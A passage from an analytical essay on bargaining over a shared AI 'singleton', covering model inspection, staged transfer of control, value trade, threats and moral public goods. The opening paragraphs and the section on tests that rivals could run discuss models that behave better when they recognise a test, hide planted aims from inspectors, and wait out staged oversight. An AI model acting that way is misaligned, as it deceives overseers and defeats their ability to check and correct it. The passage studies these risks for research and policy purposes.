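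A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. A capable machine would probably recognise an inspection just before activation as the most important test it would ever face.

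These experiments suggest that inspectors with full access to a model could uncover its aims, but that anyone else would struggle to. They were also easier than the real task. The researchers planted the aims themselves, so they knew what a correct answer looked like, and none of the models was close to being able to take over the world. Success by three teams on one model is weak evidence of how often inspectors would succeed against a determined rival.

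Still, the figures show how reliable inspection would have to be. Suppose B thinks there is a one in four chance that A has planted a hidden aim, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If inspectors who catch 42 per cent of hidden aims find nothing, B can be about 84 per cent sure that the machine is honest, which is less than the 90 per cent it needs with linear values. For B to reach 90 per cent, inspectors would have to catch at least two-thirds of hidden aims, even if B had no other doubts. With square-root values, B would be confident enough without any inspection.

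Parties without experts would gain less from these checks. A small country might have a right to inspect the machine but have to rely on another country's engineers to tell it what they found. All parties would also need to know that the machine A switched on was the one they had inspected. They could compare digital fingerprints of the software, but would have to check the hardware too.

### Keeping some control afterwards

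Dividing control would copy the most successful feature of the American example. The creators could design the machine so that changing its goals would require the consent of every party whose values those goals protect. This is stronger than the rule in Forethought's proposal that six of nine founders must agree, which six founders could use against the other three. It is also safer than giving each party a veto over everything the machine does, because a party could block only changes to the existing terms.

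A veto over changes is useless if the singleton can ignore it. A stronger safeguard would let B damage the singleton if A broke the agreement. Suppose A is certain to win but B can destroy a fraction c of everything. By the earlier formula for linear values, the Nash solution then gives B a share of c/2. To support a promised share of 0.4, B would therefore need a switch that could destroy four-fifths of the singleton's value. Few creators would want to give a partner such a switch. If nine founders each had one, and each had a one in a thousand chance every year of using it rashly, the chance that at least one would do so within a century would be 59 per cent.

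Money held in escrow is a milder form of the same idea. Assadi cites a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums and lose them if they break the treaty, and suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. For a singleton, someone would have to hold the deposit beyond its reach, and anyone who could do that might be strong enough to stop it from becoming a singleton.

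The rising party could also give away some of the sources of its strength. Fearon notes that when a state gained territory in classical European diplomacy, it was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. Similarly, A could hand B half of the computers that run the machine. Tomasik suggests a balance of factions within each galaxy, so that people there could keep one another in check. Distant inspectors might not help, since cheaters in a galaxy could destroy them. Even with such a balance, one faction might eliminate the others in some galaxies, and news of this could take millions of years to reach anyone else.

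Creators might also transfer power to the singleton in stages and stop if something went wrong. This would help them find mistakes, but it would do little to protect them against a party or a machine that can wait. A machine with a hidden aim that would be easiest to pursue after the last stage has a strong reason to behave well until then.

Proceeding in stages doesn't solve the commitment problem either. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which one state takes territory from another and grows stronger with each piece. If its strength grows smoothly, the two never fight. It demands a little more each time, but never more than its neighbour will just accept, so the neighbour's share keeps shrinking. A sudden jump in strength, such as the capture of a mountain pass, can bring war instead. In Powell's version, where a fight destroys a fraction d of what the states are dividing, it takes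 a jump of at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If d is a tenth, that is about 11 percentage points. Switching on a singleton all at once would raise A's chance of winning by 40 points, from 60 per cent to 100.

A gradual transfer would avoid that jump, but B would still have to receive its share before it lost its leverage. In the two-period example, B could expect to get 36 per cent of everything by fighting at the start. If A's later promises are worthless, A would have to delay full control until B had received at least that share of all future value, however many stages there were. Stages of a few years each couldn't come close to this unless B received something that A could not later take back.

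### Tests that rivals could run

Contests between builders and inspectors would help to show whether a built-in goal can replace an enforcer. The builders would train a model to pursue the agreed goals, or secretly train it to favour one side, and would win a large prize for deceiving the inspectors. The inspectors would come from the other side and have full access to the model but no hints. If they caught well over two-thirds of the rigged models, and still did so as models became more capable, even parties with linear values would have some reason to trust inspection. If the builders usually won, building a promise into a machine would make it little more reliable than the builder's own word.

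Researchers could test whether a concession would last by giving a model a minor goal that conflicted with its main one, having it help train its successor, and repeating this for many generations. A concession to a weak party would be a minor goal of this kind. If the minor goal usually faded, weak parties should insist on keeping control over later changes, and they should keep their leverage if nobody could offer them that control.

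The most convincing test would involve two governments that distrust each other. They could build a modest shared system, perhaps one that monitors a treaty, and let each government's own experts examine it. If both then gave up something valuable because they trusted the system, and neither found a way to cheat over the following years, creators with much more at stake would have a precedent to follow.

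## How much the concessions would be worth

Even if the creators find such a precedent convincing, strike their bargain and keep it, how much each party gains depends on what it wants, and especially on whether its values are diminishing or linear.

### Dividing the galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people's values will converge, but they think trade could make up for much of the disagreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they imagine a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, and both get almost everything they want. If a billion galaxies of similar size were within reach, the utilitarians would give up only a billionth of them.

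The minority might get this deal even if it started with very little power, because it asks for things few other people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the minority to a multimillionaire who tries to collect every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can end up with most of the coins, since most of their owners would rather have his money.

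Parties can also trade because they differ about timing or risk. Someone who mainly wants to help people alive today could sell her claims on distant galaxies for resources she can use now. If aliens may already have settled a galaxy, a cautious owner might sell his claim on it to someone more willing to take the risk. Most of these trades would happen before anyone had travelled that far, so people would be exchanging claims and options.

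But the division works so well only because a single group wants the distant galaxies. If ten equally strong groups wanted them for incompatible purposes, each could expect about a tenth of them, and the people who were happy with the Milky Way would have nothing more to give those groups.

### One use of resources for two sets of values

Groups that want the same galaxies might still find a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores highly on two value systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which would please both people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

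Suppose two parties with linear values each control half of all resources. If they use their halves separately, each gets 0.5 on a scale where 1 means using everything in the best way it knows. If they put everything into a hybrid good that scores q on both scales, each gets q. Both therefore gain a lot if q is 0.9, but are worse off than with no deal if q is 0.4.

Even a perfect hybrid can at most double what two equal parties get. A hundred parties could in principle gain a hundredfold, but only if one use of resources were nearly ideal for all hundred value systems. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) says that in most cases no such use would exist.

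Moorhouse and MacAskill are also pessimistic about two parties with linear values. Such parties want as much value as possible from each unit of resources, which may require a very specific arrangement. They think the great majority of experiences would produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. If so, a hybrid that also has to suit someone else could easily be worth less to each party than the 0.5 it can get alone.

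Similar values don't necessarily make for a better deal. Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship matters most, but they worship different deities. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably make a good deal with Claudia, perhaps by building her temples in forests and leaving the forests wild. She and Bob have less to offer each other because nobody can give the same act of worship to both deities. Center on Long-Term Risk's two superpowers also had little to gain from a deal, but that was because neither would lose much if the other won. Annie might lose nearly everything if Bob won and still find no compromise better than splitting the universe.

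Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best are in Annie and Bob's position, even though they would seem like ideal partners based only on how much they have in common.

### Will rich people want more galaxies?

Much therefore depends on how many parties have linear values when they bargain. Few people now seem to care whether they get one galaxy or a billion, but they may start to once they have everything else they want. As people become richer, they satisfy wants for which more soon adds little, such as food and comfort, and spend the rest on wants for which the value of having more falls slowly or not at all.

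Some people hope that these remaining wants will be altruistic, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that selfish wants can be linear too. A person might prefer two thousand blissful copies of himself to one thousand, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival has. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people altruistic, and it is weaker still because billionaires reinvest much of their income, so the $50 billion may be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

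Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic values, then perhaps one in a hundred of those with linear values of any kind will be an altruist. Altruists would then start out as a larger share of those competing for distant galaxies than of the population, but still a small share.

This gives them a reason to bargain early. While most people still want ordinary things, they might trade their claims to remote galaxies for a promise of security and comfort. Once they are enormously rich, they may want the galaxies for themselves. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than once they know whom it favours.

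### Threats

Trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but a threat can leave its target worse off. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice announces that she will mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he thinks are worthless. Either way, Bob would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

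Earlier, B gained leverage by being able to destroy part of what the parties were dividing. At worst, that leaves everyone with nothing. Alice can make the outcome worse than nothing for Bob, and the cost to her may be small. Suppose that people use a fraction t of all resources to carry out threats, that the rest goes to things Bob values, and that he thinks a unit of the worst things is k times as bad as a unit of the best is good. For Bob, the outcome is then worth

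(1 − t) − kt = 1 − (1 + k)t

If k is 1 and t is one hundredth, the threats make him lose 2 per cent of the value of the best possible outcome. If k is 100, the same threats leave him with slightly less than nothing. In the earlier example, two linear parties with a perfect hybrid good could each move from 0.5 to 1. Threats that used a hundredth of their resources could wipe out both that gain and the original 0.5.

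Bob can lose heavily even if nobody ever carries out a threat. People with decent values may be unwilling to make threats, in which case they would make concessions to extortionists without ever receiving any. A badly designed bargain could also reward people who would create a hell, as Cederborg's random draw does by giving them leverage.

A singleton could probably enforce a ban on threats, since nobody could defy it, but its creators would first have to agree on what counts as a threat. Existing laws punish blackmail and threats of violence but usually allow people to threaten to withhold a benefit. Forethought notes that no legal system has drawn a line that excludes every threat of the kind Alice makes, and suspects that an objective line would be very hard to draw. The ban would also take effect too late to stop threats made during negotiations over the singleton, when they would be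 most useful.

### Bans by a majority

A minority can also lose what it values most even when nobody wishes it harm. Most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most voters have little use for these drugs, but a minority values them highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society. MacAskill suggests that, for someone who cares only about pleasure, such laws may ban the best goods that money can buy.

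The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose 2 per cent of people own a fair share of the galaxies and want to fill them with minds enjoying some intense experience that everyone else finds distasteful. If a law banned this, the other 98 per cent would lose almost nothing and the minority would lose nearly everything. The minority could pay for permission in a market, but under majority rule the majority doesn't have to consider how much the ban harms anyone else. Some people may vote for it mainly to show which side they are on.

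The minority could offer to buy back its freedom, but the majority might refuse if it held the ban sacred. It would be safer to settle the question beforehand, for example with a constitutional right to use one's own territory in any way that doesn't involve cruelty. The parties would then have to define cruelty, and too broad a right would protect a torturer on a remote star, the case Yudkowsky worried about.

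### How much of the best future would people get?

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these considerations to ask whether trade would produce a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the value it could have had. They measure value by whichever moral view is correct, and since nobody knows which view that is, they consider several types.

On some views, value has an upper limit, so a good enough future can't get much better. On linear views, there is no such limit. Views with a limit differ over whether extra good things can make up for bad ones. They can if people add the two together. But if people count them separately, more good things don't improve a future that has already reached the upper limit for them, while each bad thing still makes it worse.

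| Type of moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, good and bad added together, bad not much weightier | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad added together, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
| Linear, bad not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view fits well with others | The same |
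| Linear, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

They conclude from this that preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, because threats do damage according to most of these views. They add that since some views are so easy to satisfy, it would be foolish not to set aside the few resources those views need.

MacAskill has also estimated the expected value of the future, provided that humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised the estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments about trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, say that this is MacAskill's best guess and that it excludes futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale.

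The figure is an average, not the chance of a great future. It would be 7 per cent if there were a 7 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 93 per cent chance of a worthless one, but also if the future were certain to be 7 per cent as good as the best. It also doesn't measure how many people's values a singleton would serve. A singleton could satisfy nearly everybody and still score badly if most people had overlooked something important.

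Leaving terrible futures out of the model matters a great deal because threats could do so much damage. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essay series that includes this work, criticizes the series for using a model of value that gives every future a score above zero. Moorhouse replied to a similar point in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, saying that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused and that they don't think such futures very unlikely. He also warned against reading a low percentage as a bleak forecast, since a world with real joy and none of today's harm and pain might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

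### Paying for what everyone values a little

Hybrid goods do little for large numbers of people with linear values, but Forethought's work on *moral public goods* describes another kind of deal that might do more. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. The economist Milton Friedman described the basic problem in 1962. Poverty distressed him, but he was equally glad to see it relieved whoever paid. Many people might therefore give only if everyone else did.

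Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone's values are linear, and each person values a galaxy of his own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If they all choose copies of themselves, each gets 1 unit of value. If they all produce the shared good, each gets 1,000 units, because there are a million galaxies of it and each is worth a thousandth of a unit to him.

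However, each person does better if only the others contribute. If one man keeps his galaxy for himself while the other 999,999 contribute, he gets 1 unit from his copies and 999.999 from the shared good, for a total of 1,000.999. He would get 1,000 by contributing. If everyone reasons this way and keeps their own galaxy, they each get 1 unit.

They could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough people join. One stubborn or confused person can ruin a contract that requires every signature. If it requires only 90 per cent, each person may hope that the others will reach the threshold without him. Forethought modelled a contract of this second kind for 100 million people who value the shared good at a hundred-thousandth of their private projects. Each would give up $1 and receive benefits he values at $900, yet the contract had only a 0.001 per cent chance of success. If they valued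 the shared good a hundred times as much, the chance rose to 99 per cent. With advanced technology, a person who saw such a contract coming might cheat by altering his own mind so that he no longer cared about the shared good and nobody would ask him to pay for it.

Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, and Forethought thinks taxes are still the best solution available. It also wants many people to hold power, and a larger version of its example shows why. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each extra dollar spent on necessities is worth less to them than the last, while the value they place on private projects and on the shared good rises in proportion to spending. Each person values a dollar spent on their private projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

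| Who decides | Necessities | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The ruler spends nothing on the shared good because nobody matches his contribution. When ten billion people act together, each gives up one dollar for every ten billion dollars spent on the shared good. With fewer than five billion people, each would still prefer to spend the money on private projects.

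Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but opposes dividing the world into millions of independent communities that nobody can tax. A few governments might be enough. If the million galaxy owners lived in ten states of 100,000, each citizen would give up 1 unit in tax and get 100 from what his own state produced, so he would have reason to vote for the tax, though he wouldn't in a state of fewer than a thousand people. A shared singleton that maximised an equally weighted sum of everyone's values would choose the shared good without a vote.

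This supports the claim that a singleton would serve many sets of values, but in an odd way. The singleton would carry out something that all its creators valued, and they would all prefer the result to acting separately. But every galaxy would hold the same thing, and the singleton would carry out none of the private projects for which its creators might have demanded concessions.

The result depends on people sharing at least one value while also wanting different things for themselves. They would not need a deal if their values fully converged, and they would have no shared good to fund if their values had nothing in common. Even people who share a value may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist who values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the good of everyone would do better by joining a billion fellow nationalists than by joining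 all ten billion people. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

How much the concessions would be worth also depends on the form of people's values. Many people now seem to give away a fixed share of their income, however much good a dollar will do, so making the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it. Other people might want a fixed amount for themselves and care only about the shared good after that. A single ruler of this type would set aside only his own amount before spending on the shared good, whereas ten billion such people would each set one aside.

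Forethought suggests that even a dictator might contribute to widely shared goods through what is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain enormous numbers of beings who reason much as he does. If he chooses the shared good, that is evidence that they will too, and he values what they produce even though he can never meet them. This removes the temptation to leave the contributing to others, but only if he accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and believes that his decisions are closely enough correlated with theirs.

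### Would altruists gain influence?

All these results depend on who holds resources when the parties bargain. Christiano (2013) was optimistic about this in *Why might the future be good?*, which contrasts two ways a good future might come about. People might pursue their own interests and bargain with one another, or altruists might deliberately make the world better. Christiano gave more weight to the second, and suspected that altruists would create most of the future's value even with only 1 per cent of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create large new populations, or to make sure that the minds they do create are happy.

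Christiano also expected altruists' share to grow. He relied on the earlier argument that patient people save more and so come to own most wealth, and added that they might have more children to shape the future. Desires about one's own near future would gradually lose influence to desires about what the world will be like. He thought people's long-term wishes were mostly decent, and that a successful bargain among them would be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse.

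Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replied that fanatics care about the distant future too. To show what follows, Crawford used the *replicator equation*, which describes how groups grow or shrink as shares of a population:

rate of change of x = x × (f − average f)

Here x is a group's share and f is the rate at which it spreads. If people with roughly Christiano's values start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, compared with 1 for people who care only about the short term, they reach about 10 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. But if there are also fanatics who start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8, Christiano's group peaks at about 20 per cent and then declines.

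Crawford chose these rates as illustrations and admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for ever. Christiano's group might have better judgement and be more willing to cooperate, but fanatics might recruit better in a crisis and have fewer scruples about seizing power. People who care only about the short term can also change the distant future by accident, while careful altruists hesitate. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to say which group will win.

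This is a strong reply to the claim that altruists' influence will reliably grow, though it gives no reason to expect the opposite. For a singleton, the date of the bargain may matter more than the long run, because whoever had the better position at that point could try to make the terms permanent. In Crawford's example with fanatics, Christiano's group would have about 10 per cent after five years and the fanatics about 9 per cent. After ten years, they would have about 18 and 71 per cent.

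Christiano also seems to disagree with Moorhouse and MacAskill about how much small differences in values matter. He thought that wanting people with some morally irrelevant trait to flourish was not so different from wanting people to flourish. If he is right, a nationalist's galaxy is nearly as good as an altruist's. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect small differences to become large once technology lets people pursue exactly what they want, which would make the nationalist's galaxy much less valuable to anyone else.

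### What we would need to know about people's values

We could learn something about linear values by studying people who suddenly become very rich. If they soon ran out of things they wanted for themselves and cared little about what happened to the rest of their money, most people might be content with a small part of the universe. If they kept finding new things to compete for, a contest over distant galaxies would be more likely.

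It would also help to know how much people value goods they share. Researchers could ask them to choose between one galaxy devoted to their own culture and a larger number devoted to something that everybody values. Forethought thinks most people might value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared goods, and finds ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. A tax on today's population could make everyone much better off if the ratio were a million, but there would be far too few people for this to work if it were a trillion. Experiments could also test whether donors change how much they give when they learn that a gift will do a hundred times as much good as they thought.

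Researchers could also ask how much happiness people think would make up for a given amount of torture, and how many people would carry out a cruel threat to get what they want. Even a few people willing to do so could make the bargain worthless to anyone who thinks suffering weighs a hundred times as much as happiness.
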